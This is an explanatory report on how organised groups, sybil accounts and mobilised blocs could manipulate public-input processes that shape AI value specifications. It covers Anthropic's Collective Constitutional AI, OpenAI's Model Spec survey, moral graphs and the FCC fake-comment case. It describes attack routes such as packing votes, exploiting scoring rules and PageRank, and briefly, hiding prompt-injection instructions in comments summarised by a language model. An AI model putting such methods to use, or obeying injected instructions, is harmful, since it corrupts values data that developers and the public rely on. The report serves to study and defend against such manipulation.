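# Manipulation and Capture of Crowd-Sourced AI Values by Organised Groups

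## How the public's views become an AI system's values, and what could go wrong

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, whose behaviour depends partly on choices their developers make. These choices include whether the chatbot will recommend a political party, how bluntly it corrects a false belief, and what it refuses to help with. Developers write many of these choices down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution. Both documents are value specifications, which are written or data-based statements of how an AI system should behave that developers use to train or steer it.

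Since 2023 some developers and researchers have asked large numbers of people to help write value specifications for AI systems. A public-input process is any procedure that builds a value specification from many people's answers. Supporters argue that a handful of companies should not settle AI systems' values alone for everyone who uses their products. But a process open to the public is also open to organised groups, meaning people or accounts that act together to move the result towards a shared aim. A political campaign, an industry lobby or one person with a few hundred accounts might try this. Researchers have run few direct tests of such attacks on AI values, so much of the evidence comes from similar systems such as crowd-sourced fact-checking, public consultations and online polls.

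### How answers reach a model

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, after which it can write fluently but has no settled way of treating users. One common way to shape how it treats users is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at several answers to the same question and mark the ones they prefer, and the records of their choices are called preference data. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the first model over many rounds towards answers that the second model scores highly.

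Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, extends RLHF by having a language model do much of the comparing, guided by a list of written principles called a constitution. The model gets two answers and a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" and picks the answer that fits better. The developer then trains on those picks. A constitution is a natural place for the public to contribute, because anybody can read a list of principles and argue with it, which is much harder to do with a hundred thousand recorded preferences.

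Either kind of material can come from the public by much the same route. A convener, the person or body that runs the process, recruits participants, asks them questions, combines their answers and turns the result into principles or preference data. A developer then trains a model on it. An organised group can therefore influence the model without having access to it, by targeting an earlier stage and letting the developer's training carry the change through. But the change has to survive every later stage, and conveners discard much of the material.

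### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to steer AI, ran a process of this kind from recruitment to a trained model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company supplied 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography. The team screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

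Participants used Polis, open-source software that lets people vote on one another's short statements and groups them by how they vote. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and moderation left 275 statements. Each remaining statement therefore received at most about 140 votes on average, or votes from roughly one participant in seven. So fewer people would have had to vote differently to change the outcome for any one statement than the sample of a thousand suggests.

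From the 275, the team kept those with the highest agreement across both opinion groups that Polis had found. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They merged near-duplicates and reworded the rest as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became the principle quoted above.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "public" model used the new list of principles, and the "standard" model used Anthropic's existing one. The two lists shared about half their concepts. The public list had more about objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and over half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while the standard list leaned towards forbidding bad behaviour.

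The resulting models were similarly capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad knowledge test, against 72.4% for the standard model, and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 85.2%. It showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Its answers to opinion-poll questions matched those of Americans slightly less well than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model declining more often to give an opinion. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and rated the standard model slightly higher on harmlessness.

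Because only the constitution differed, the comparison is good evidence that changing the constitution changes the model. It is weaker evidence that the model follows its constitution, since the team had no direct measure of that. An attacker who controlled the whole constitution would have real influence, though in this experiment swapping half the concepts moved most scores only a little. The experiment did not test how far a single planted principle would move a model.

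### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, judged how a chatbot should answer delicate requests. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI selected, ranked four candidate answers to each, and explained the ranking. They also scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own. They did not read OpenAI's Model Spec or propose rules for it.

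OpenAI compared those rankings with the Spec using a language model it called the Model Spec Ranker, which read the Spec and ranked the same four answers. People agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI warned that another model might interpret it differently. The ranker had also been trained on earlier human preference data, which probably shifted its interpretation towards what people like. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal review adopted some, deferred others and set others aside.

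The two designs have different weak points. In the 2023 process, members of the public wrote the candidate principles and a formula did most of the selecting, so a bloc that joined could have tried to influence the wording directly. OpenAI's participants ranked answers that OpenAI had generated, and wrote reasons and criteria for single prompts. Researchers and a language model used that material to draft changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal review made the final decision. A bloc of participants therefore has less direct influence over the text, and more depends on the people running the exercise.

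The same survey also produced data closer to what developers train on. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published around 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for a good answer to each of 986 prompts. In a follow-up study with 982 participants, people preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the participant pool.

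More important here, the fuller version of CoVal can give a criterion backed by one enthusiast nearly as much weight as one backed by a moderately favourable crowd. On average, only about 17 people dealt with each prompt, and only the author of a new criterion rated it. The scoring rule multiplies a criterion's average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that its author alone rated 10 therefore scores 10, while one that 17 people rated 5 on average scores 5 × 17^¼, or about 10.2. This rule is a sensible way to keep unusual views visible in CoVal, which OpenAI released as a research tool for measuring models, but it would be a poor one for a dataset used to train them.

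### Where things stood at the end of 2026

Neither company has put its document to a public vote. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes as a crucial part of training. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that it runs to 79 pages, compared with a much shorter 2023 version that drew on sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The new constitution itself, *Claude's Constitution*, credits many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models.

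Anthropic's outside consultation in 2026 was mostly by invitation. Scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups took part in talks that the company hoped might inform the constitution, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI joined Anthropic at a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable with religious groups, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reported alongside scepticism from advocates of AI regulation. Inviting participants more or less rules out fake accounts, but it gives anyone seeking influence a reason to target the choice of guests. Anthropic consulted the public at scale through an opinion poll, which asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI but did not ask them to write rules for it (Anthropic, 2026).

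Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Public feedback is one input among several, and the company still lists its collective alignment work as a way to gather it.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs the broadest regular rounds of public consultation. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) counts six dialogues and more than 10,000 participants that year, and lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the project's partners. In 2026 the project put questions to 1,041 people in 64 countries in May and 1,103 people in 69 countries in August. In October it published lessons from a test of how models handle free expression, which it had built with 2,200 people in the US, the UK and India.

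That last item is typical of how the project now uses public input. Agnew, its research director, describes using the answers as the ground truth for evaluations, which are tests that score a model's behaviour. In one exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias. An evaluation influences a model less directly than a constitution does, because it matters only if a developer tunes the model to score well. The project reports that its evaluations influenced model tuning in 2025. A definition of political bias that several laboratories tune towards would be an attractive target for manipulation.

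For now, though, public input is mostly advisory, so a group that manipulated one of these rounds would have gained little. Neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI lists organised manipulation among the limitations of their work. Even if none occurred, that would be little evidence of how well a process would resist manipulation once a developer had to follow the result.

### Manipulation and capture

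Here, manipulation means action intended to make the result differ from what participants' sincere views would produce under the process's own rules. Capture means lasting control by one group over the result, or over the people and rules that produce it. If a convener writes slanted rules and then applies them faithfully, that is capture but not manipulation, because the result is exactly what those rules give.

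Suppose 40% of the public supports a proposed principle, and a convener recruits 1,000 people who reflect that split. The principle gets 400 votes and fails under a simple majority rule. If 500 more supporters then join, it gets 900 of 1,500 votes, or 60%, and passes.

If one organisation controls all 500 accounts, they are fake participants, often called sybils, and nobody would defend the result. If the newcomers are real people who dislike the principle but back it as part of a bargain with another group, they are voting strategically, which means reporting views they do not hold to get a better result. That is also manipulation, although each of them is entitled to take part. If the convener's own staff belong to the group, it may not need the 500 accounts, because the staff can reword the principle or move the threshold.

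The 500 might instead be real, sincere people who took part because a church, a union or a fan club sent its members a link. The tally would be the same, but some would see nothing wrong with it, since parties turn out supporters in every election and a rule against doing so would punish people for caring. Others would object that the organisers of a public-input process usually claim to report what some population wants, and 500 volunteers from one corner of that population make the report false. The answer depends on whether the process is an election, where the result belongs to those who turn up, or a measurement, where a skewed sample is a problem even if everyone in it is sincere. The 2023 experiment was plainly a measurement, with a survey company choosing who got in, so a mailing list would have achieved little. A process with an open link is usually a bit of both, and its convener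 ought to say before voting starts whether the result will be treated as an election or a measurement.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines manipulation as any action that shifts society's combined values in a direction the actor prefers. This includes persuasion and ethics teaching, so Baum accepts that some manipulation is good, since persuasive argument is essential to a healthy democracy and encouraging people to take part is arguably ethical. A definition this wide needs a separate standard for telling good manipulation from bad. Baum suggests asking whether an action improves the choice of who counts and how their views are measured and combined. By that standard, campaigns for women's suffrage are good and keeping eligible voters away is bad, but it is unclear how to judge mobilising one side of an open consultation.

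His classification is useful whichever definition one prefers. It sorts interference by which of a process's three decisions it affects (who counts, how to measure their views, or how to combine them) and by whether it happens while the process is being designed or once it is in use.

| | At the design stage | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Give a voice only to allies | Deter rivals from taking part, or tell them the wrong day |
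| How views are measured | Ask loaded questions, restrict the options | Spread disinformation, vote tactically |
| How views are combined | Draw groups to favour one side, as in gerrymandering | No entry |

Baum's examples go as far as killing rivals and forcibly assimilating them, because he has in mind a future AI powerful enough for states to fight over. He argues from political history and reports no experiments, so the table shows what could happen but not how likely it is. Fake participants belong under "who counts" and "in use" in the table. Baum's closest example is someone copying software minds in bulk to outvote everyone else.

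The table has a blank cell because Baum treats tampering with the count, for instance by hacking, as a change to the design. That seems too simple for processes in which a language model reads and summarises thousands of comments. A participant could hide instructions to the model inside a comment (prompt injection) and so change how it combines everyone's views without changing the design.

Manipulation in the design column is harder to police. Baum points out that several ways of choosing, questioning and counting people are ethically defensible, so a designer can find the one that yields the preferred answer and then defend it on principle. The 2023 experiment used a cut-off of 95 ideas for an innocent reason, to keep the new constitution comparable with the old one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off had no true reference point and that other choices were available. But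 a reader of the finished list could not tell whether a cut-off was picked for convenience or to keep out an unwelcome statement. Huang and colleagues also released the anonymised votes and the code, so an outsider can change the cut-off and see which statements come in.

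## Why broad public input might resist manipulation

Letting outsiders recheck the count is one protection against manipulation. Supporters of public input usually start with a simpler point, that a crowd is harder to manipulate than a few people. That claim combines several arguments, some much stronger than others.

### Dilution

If a convener picks 1,000 people at random, a group that makes up 0.1% of the population gets one seat on average. It might get two or three by luck, but its chance of getting ten or more is about 1 in 9 million, and ten seats would still be only 1% of the votes. Organisation does not help, because the group's leaders have no say over who is invited. To gain one more seat on average, they would have to win over another 0.1% of the population, which is 260,000 people in a country of 260 million adults.

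Suppose instead that the convener posts a link and 1,000 ordinary people respond. If the group sends 500 members, it holds a third of the votes. Under a simple majority rule, it can then pass anything that slightly more than a quarter of the other participants support. Those 500 are about one in 520 of its members, and a moderately successful newsletter would be enough to recruit them. If 10,000 ordinary people respond, the group needs 5,000 members to keep its third, which is still less than 2% of its 260,000 members. Broad participation therefore protects the result only when the convener controls who takes part.

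Random selection also protects less well in practice than in theory, because most people ignore survey invitations. Suppose 5% of people accept, but the group has told its members to look out for the invitation and all of them accept. The group then fills about 2% of the places, or 20 seats in 1,000 instead of one. Demographic quotas like those in Anthropic's 2023 experiment would not prevent this, because a group united by an opinion can have members in every demographic category.

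Survey companies draw participants from people who have signed up with them, so the number of seats a group can expect depends on its share of the company's panel. If a group added 2,000 accounts to a panel of 100,000, it could expect about 20 seats in a sample of 1,000, whether the accounts belonged to 2,000 members or to one person.

Dilution also assumes that the process adds votes together, but some processes don't. CoVal's scoring rule, for example, can give one enthusiast's criterion almost as much weight as a crowd's. Each participant handled about 17 prompts on average, so one participant in a thousand could have that much weight on 17 different questions. A rule that took the median rating would have capped this weight. OpenAI cautions that different prompts, populations and ways of combining answers lead to different criteria and scores, so having a thousand participants does not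 by itself determine the result.

### Cost and visibility

A second argument is that a random sample of the public is harder to manipulate than the people who currently produce preference data. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that RLHF usually relies on a small set of paid raters. A resourceful outsider could bribe them or, less directly, try to influence them through the political climate they live in. Bribing a random sample is harder because the outsider does not know who will be in it until the convener draws the names. The outsider could instead try to persuade the public at large, but shifting 5% of the sample that way means shifting about 5% of the country, or 13 million adults in the example above.

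Nobody can hide a campaign to change 13 million minds. If the campaign is honest, it is also hard to call it manipulation, because changing that many minds is ordinary politics and a process that measures public opinion ought to register it. The argument that manipulation would take too much effort is therefore a good one for a well-drawn sample, but it mostly fails for an open call. An organised group can email its members a link with almost no effort, and the 500 who follow it all want the result, so they have little reason to report the email.

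Exposure does not deter every manipulator. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) separates manipulation that biases a result from manipulation that disrupts the process. Biasing typically means filling the process with colluding people or bots, and it works only while the result still looks legitimate, so exposure defeats it. Disruption aims to destroy trust in the result, so getting caught can help it succeed. For example, a company that does not want the public to write its chatbot's constitution could benefit from an obvious flood of fake votes. The paper also mentions that attackers could hack in and change the results directly, which a larger crowd would not prevent.

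An older objection comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, who argued in a 1965 book on collective action that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake, even when the large group stands to lose more in total. The benefits of a successful campaign go to everyone in the group, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is stronger in a large group, where each person's share is tiny and nobody notices who didn't help.

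Suppose a proposed principle would have chatbots steer people with tax questions towards paid advisers. Each year, this would be worth $50 million to ten firms and cost 100 million users a dollar each. The users would lose twice as much as the firms would gain. But each firm has $5 million at stake, enough to pay for a campaign, and no sensible user would spend fifteen minutes on a consultation to save a dollar. Most responses to an open call on that principle would come from the ten firms and whoever they had recruited.

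Olson allowed that large groups can organise if they offer a reward that only contributors receive. The fee that a survey company pays its participants is one such reward. A user who would not spend fifteen minutes to secure a principle worth a dollar to them may do so for a five-dollar fee. A paid random sample therefore answers Olson's objection fairly well, in addition to its effect on dilution.

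Olson's argument is weaker where taking part requires almost no effort. Voting on a Polis statement takes seconds, and many people join online campaigns with nothing material to gain, so a large and enthusiastic public can sometimes outvote a small lobby. His logic is a better guide to who drafts the statements, recruits voters and keeps taking part for years than to who votes once.

A convener could also count in a way that favours breadth over intensity. *Resourced Authority* (2026) contains a formal model of this kind for deciding whether an AI agent may operate. It multiplies the total value that supporters place on the agent by the effective number of supporters, does the same for opponents, and authorises the agent if the difference clears a threshold. In a made-up example, one wealthy backer with 100 units at stake scores 1 × 100 = 100. Fifty opponents with one unit each score 50 ×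 50 = 2,500 and win, although they have half as much at stake in total.

However, a rule that rewards broad support also rewards the appearance of it. If the backer spreads the same 100 units over 50 apparent supporters, that side scores 50 × 100 = 5,000 and wins. In *Resourced Authority*, the manipulator is the AI agent itself, which can groom its own reputation among the people who decide on it, but the weakness is the same. The paper defines robustness to mean that no manipulation up to a certain size changes the decision, and leaves proving it as an open problem.

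### Asking for more than a slogan

The arguments so far concern how many people take part, but Klingefjord and colleagues focus on what the process asks of them. A campaign can teach thousands of people a slogan in a week, but it cannot so easily give them a history of living by it, so a process that asks about that history should be harder to sway. Their method, moral graph elicitation, is the most developed attempt at this, and OpenAI funded its first trial.

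The process begins with an interview about a difficult request someone might make to ChatGPT. Participants in the trial chose from three: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and someone asks which weapons the 6 January rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing it protects, or asks about a time the participant lived by it or a person they admire who does.

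The chatbot uses the answers to write a "values card", which has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things the person pays attention to when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues count something as a value only if people use it to make choices and do not treat it merely as a means to something else. One card from the parenting question, "Igniting Curiosity", lists signs of genuine interest and chances to guide someone towards their passions. Participants can edit their card until they are satisfied. The software then looks for an existing card with the same meaning and, if it finds one, asks the participant whether that card fits.

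Participants then compare cards. GPT-4 writes stories about a person who used to go by one value and now goes by another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Each participant reads three stories and answers whether the person in each became wiser. Becoming wiser means that the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old value. Where most voters agree that the person became wiser, the software draws a link from the old value to the new. The cards and links together form the moral graph.

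PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, then picks the winning values in each context. It models someone who wanders around the graph, following links from each value to a wiser one and occasionally jumping to a value at random. A value's score is the share of time the wanderer spends on it, so a link from a highly ranked value counts for more than a link from a low-ranked one. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring by referral, where an employer asks everyone for the best person they know and follows the chain, rather than asking everyone to vote for a candidate.

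### What the trial tested

One requirement that Klingefjord and colleagues set for any such method is robustness, meaning that "it should be hard for a resourceful third party to influence the target". They argue that values cards are somewhat harder to fabricate than opinions, because people learn what to pay attention to only by acting on a value regularly. *OpenAI x DFT*, the first write-up of the trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, concludes that a marketing campaign with a new slogan is unlikely to get into the graph.

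The trial had 500 American participants, recruited through Prolific to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Participants produced 85 distinct values and 100 links between those values, and 97% of participants reached a values card, including people who had opened with "Abortion is murder".

As a robustness check, the team had a language model rate how ideological each person's first message was, based on whether it echoed political slogans, passed strong judgement on other people's lives or tried to persuade. They found no correlation between these ratings and answers to a survey question about whether the values each person had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

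This is decent evidence that the interview does not put ideological people off, though one might have expected it to. It is very weak evidence about influence on the graph. The survey recorded how people felt about their cards, which came from a fluent chatbot that had just spent several minutes showing interest in them. Nobody tried to manipulate the graph, so the trial could not show how hard that would be. A direct test would pay some participants to promote a particular value and compare the resulting graph with one built without them.

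One interview, which Klingefjord and colleagues published in full, shows this filtering. The participant's opening answer on abortion, that it would be murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want, got the highest ideology rating of any response to that question. After some questions about her own life, the chatbot offered a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, saying that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot reassured her that the card was specific to her. She objected again, and when asked once more, repeated that it should apply only to fellow Christians. The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the published card does not include that condition.

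The designers would probably say the method worked here, because it removed the part of her answer that set one faith above the others. But it did so over her objections, and a chatbot with different instructions could have removed something else. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which set out the plan in 2023, acknowledges that the chatbot might plant values that serve whoever runs the system, a danger it calls "leading the witness".

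In a footnote, Klingefjord and colleagues limit their claim to well-meaning ideological people, such as someone who falls back on a slogan about an issue they have not thought much about. They write that malicious people will require other measures, and they leave hacking and sophisticated bad actors to later work. Their evidence therefore does not cover the resourceful third parties that the requirement was about.

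### What a determined bloc could do to a moral graph

With 500 people reading three stories each, the trial collected at most 1,500 votes, or only about 15 for each of the 100 links. If 10 of 15 sincere voters rejected a proposed link and 5 accepted it, six more accepting votes would create the link under a simple majority rule.

*OpenAI x DFT* describes a stricter rule, which discards a link if a substantial minority thinks it points the wrong way or if the answers are too scattered. If a substantial minority means a quarter or more, the bloc in this example needs 26 votes instead of six. At 15 minutes each, that is still only six and a half hours of work. The stricter rule also makes blocking easy, since five opposing votes would now remove a link that all 15 sincere voters accept. A bloc that could not get its own value to the top could still remove the links that put a competing value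 there.

Random sampling ought to keep such blocs small. But the software shows each person the three stories closest to their own card, so like-minded people tend to see the same ones. A group with 2% of the population expects 10 seats in a sample of 500, and therefore 30 votes. Those votes would have little effect if they were spread over 100 links. But if all ten members have similar cards and get the same three stories, they cast ten votes on each of those links, where the average is 15. The matching step is meant to show people stories relevant to their own concerns, but it removes much of the protection that sampling provides.

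In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute foresaw that groups would claim their own value as the wiser one. It hoped these attempts would appear as loops in the graph, with group A's votes pointing one way and group B's the other, and proposed erasing those votes and leaving the dispute to some other procedure. That should detect two organised groups opposing each other, but not one organised group facing an unorganised public, because no loop forms without organised opposition. The trial produced a single small loop, which is about what one would expect when no blocs took part.

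PageRank then makes each link matter more. Suppose five values link to a value W, which leads its context, and a bloc creates one link from W to its own value X. If a value with no incoming links scores 1, and the wanderer follows a link 85% of the time, as in PageRank's traditional setting, then W scores 1 + 0.85 × 5 = 5.25. X scores 1 + 0.85 × 5.25, or about 5.46, so it outranks W with one incoming link to W's five.

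Klingefjord and colleagues want the ranking to behave this way because it lets a good idea from a few people rise. Their example is "Informed Autonomy". Of 60 participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, 22%, or about 13 people, arrived at that value, more than at any other. It climbed the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, while it slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. The ranking could also raise a value that 13 well-briefed campaigners brought in. Other participants would still have to judge each step to be wiser, which is a serious check with several hundred independent votes per link but a weak one with 15.

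Open entry would make things worse, judging by a mathematical result about web pages. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) models a spammer who can add any number of pages for free and link them in any way. It proves that a ranking that uses no trusted pages has no resistance to such a spammer. In the proof, the spammer builds an exact copy of the whole web. Any ranking must then give at least half of the total score to one of the two copies, and without trusted pages nothing distinguishes the spam copy from the original.

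A moral graph is somewhat harder to manipulate than the web, because adding a card takes an interview, the software merges near-copies, and other people vote on the links. But a bloc that can easily get many accounts controls both the cards and the votes, which puts it in nearly the same position as the spammer in the proof. The remedy for the web is to make the wanderer's random jumps land only on a trusted page, so that a spammer has to gain control of pages that already rank highly. Farach-Colton and colleagues improve on this by computing several such rankings from different trusted pages and taking each page's lowest score.

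Applied to values, that remedy would require someone to decide in advance which values or which people to trust, and Klingefjord and colleagues present avoiding that decision as a strength of their method. A possible compromise is to let anyone submit a card but count only the votes of a random sample. Good ideas could then come from anywhere, and a bloc would have to persuade people it had not chosen. This would probably improve robustness more than any refinement of the interview.

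### Structured values as a general defence

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) broadens the claim about depth, arguing that both of the usual formats for value specifications are open to outside pressure. Preference data mixes what people value with fads, addictions and social pressure, and offers no way to separate them. Free text, which includes constitutions and Polis statements, accepts any sentence, even slogans such as "Family Values". Lobbyists, or anyone else with enough political or cultural power, can therefore redirect the system by controlling the wording. The paper instead proposes "thick models of value", which are formats that restrict what can count as a value. Its main worked example is the moral graph.

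Their criticism of free text is convincing, and the 2023 list of public statements, which included "The AI should be fun", supports it. There is little new evidence for their remedy. They rely on the same trial with 500 Americans for their evidence on manipulation, and describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Edelman and colleagues liken a thick model to a type system in programming, which rejects a word where the program needs a number. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the limit of the defence, because a type system accepts a wrong number. The interview can catch a slogan because it has the wrong form for a values card, but a card that a campaigner has rehearsed has the right form and can pass. They raise a similar problem in discussing negotiation between AI agents, listing as an open question how to prevent manipulation by agents that falsely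 claim to have principles.

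## Who takes part, and who only appears to

A campaigner with a well-rehearsed values card still needs a place in the process, and the number of places a campaign can fill depends largely on how the convener recruits participants. Most conveners use an open call, a paid survey panel or selection by lot. Under an open call, a bloc gains more than its share by entering large numbers of real or invented participants. With a survey panel, it has to get accounts onto the company's list before the company draws a sample. With selection by lot, its members have to accept invitations more often than other people do, and it helps if they claim to be the kind of people the convener is short of.

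### Invented people in an open call

A consultation on US internet regulation showed how easily a group can invent participants. It was not about AI, but anyone could contribute online, as in an open call for AI principles.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. US agencies generally have to invite public comment before they change a rule, and the FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to a 2021 investigation by New York's attorney general, Letitia James (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

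The FCC received fake comments both for and against repealing net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. Investigators could not identify the source of another 1.6 million on the same side, many of which gave postal addresses outside the United States. On the other side, the industry group Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. According to the campaign's internal documents, its aim was to create an appearance of "widespread grassroots support" that would give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

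Broadband for America hired contractors to obtain the comments. In one case it hired a political consultancy, which hired another firm, which hired a small advertising company, as BuzzFeed News reported in *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The companies at the end of these chains were lead generators, businesses that collect people's contact details and sell them. They were supposed to attract people with gift cards and prize draws and ask them to join the campaign. Nearly all of them made up the responses instead, according to the passages of the attorney general's report that Common Dreams (2021) published.

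A small advertising company claimed that its adverts had persuaded 1.5 million people to sign a comment. None of them had agreed to sign. The company had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database that had been online since 2016. Most of the rest came from a list it had supplied for a different FCC consultation a year earlier.

That copying exposed the fraud. Reporters at BuzzFeed News had already uncovered it in 2019, and the attorney general's office reached the same findings from the campaign's own documents. Three other firms, responsible for about 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million and to change how they run such campaigns. The office found that the organisers had ignored warning signs, but it had no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. It published its findings more than three years after the repeal.

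It is hard to show that the fakes changed the FCC's decision. About 9.3 million of them supported net neutrality and 8.5 million opposed it, so the side with more fakes lost. The law review article *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* calls the alarm "over-wrought" and blames a misunderstanding of what these consultations are. That seems right as far as the law goes, because an agency asks for comments to learn facts and hear arguments, and it learns nothing more from receiving the same argument a million times.

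A process that counts votes cannot rely on this, because the count determines the result. In Polis, for example, the result is the agreement rate. Fake participation can also harm a purely advisory process by making a decision appear to have public support, which is what the broadband industry was paying for. A developer could use large numbers of cheap responses in the same way to justify a principle it had already chosen.

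The security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out on his blog, Schneier on Security (2021), that investigators detected the net neutrality campaign because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI would make it possible to generate genuine-seeming comments at scale. Any current chatbot can do this, so a convener can no longer rely on repeated wording to expose a campaign. Checking names and addresses against a register would not have exposed the stolen identities used in 2017 either, because they belonged to real people.

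### Real people in an open call

A bloc does not need fake participants if it can send enough real supporters. The Uber consultation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation platform, is a useful case because it involved two well-organised, opposing interests and ran on Polis, the software Anthropic used in its 2023 experiment. Volunteers from Taiwan's civic technology community built vTaiwan with the government after protesters occupied parliament in 2014.

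Published accounts disagree about when the Uber consultation took place and how big it was. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) dates it to 2018, and Bertelsmann Stiftung counts more than 4,500 participants and 145 opinions. The voting records, which Moats and Tseng analysed in *Sorting a Public?*, are a better guide. They cover 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 comments from 15 July to 14 August 2015.

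The organisers did all the recruitment on record for vTaiwan's consultation on Uber, although Uber had an obvious motive to pack the vote and could reach every one of its customers through its app. According to Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, the organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, posted on social media, and paid for Facebook adverts to get a better spread of regions and a better balance of men and women. Audrey Tang, one of the volunteers behind vTaiwan, wanted professional mediators to bring in "literally all the drivers in Taiwan". The organisers mobilised both interested parties on purpose, which is reasonable in an open call when the convener knows who the parties are.

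The voting records are consistent with less visible mobilisation. On the third day, the group that wanted to regulate or suspend Uber seemed to be larger than the pro-Uber group, but by the end it was smaller. A message from Uber to its customers would produce that pattern, but so would Facebook adverts that happened to reach people who liked the app. On the second day, 14 comments arrived within two and a half hours, nearly all of them calling for tighter control of Uber or attacking the government for tolerating it. They could have come from a taxi association or from one angry person, and a moderator had reworded some of them. The votes on one of these comments were more informative than the burst. The comment urged the government to suspend Uber without consulting citizens, and it received more negative votes than any other in the exercise.

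Packing the vote would also have achieved less than it seems, because the vote did not decide the outcome. On 27 August 2015 the organisers held a public meeting, and the archive.tw (2015) transcript shows the chair giving the transport ministry 15 minutes to respond to the results, then Uber the same, with a similar slot planned for the company Taiwan Taxi. A company with more supporters would not have had more time to speak. *vTaiwan*, a 2016 article about the platform, lists several points of consensus that the government later pledged to ratify. For example, app-based taxis could operate as long as they did not undercut metered fares, and taxis no longer had to be yellow.

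In May 2019, after the transport ministry passed a new rule on ride-hailing, Uber complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments. This was a separate consultation, and the number alone does not show whether the commenters were a cross-section of the public or customers responding to a campaign. A convener who receives many sincere comments usually faces the same uncertainty.

Ignoring volume altogether can also distort the results of a consultation. Moats and Tseng describe a Danish consultation on the future of a town's schools, in which unionised teachers flooded the municipality's Facebook page with messages questioning the whole exercise. The researchers running it mapped the debate by the hashtags people used, which removed the effect of volume. The teachers had not used the hashtags, so the map showed their protest as a minor theme. The protest was an organised campaign,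 but it was also the most important thing the consultation could have learned from the people who worked in the schools.

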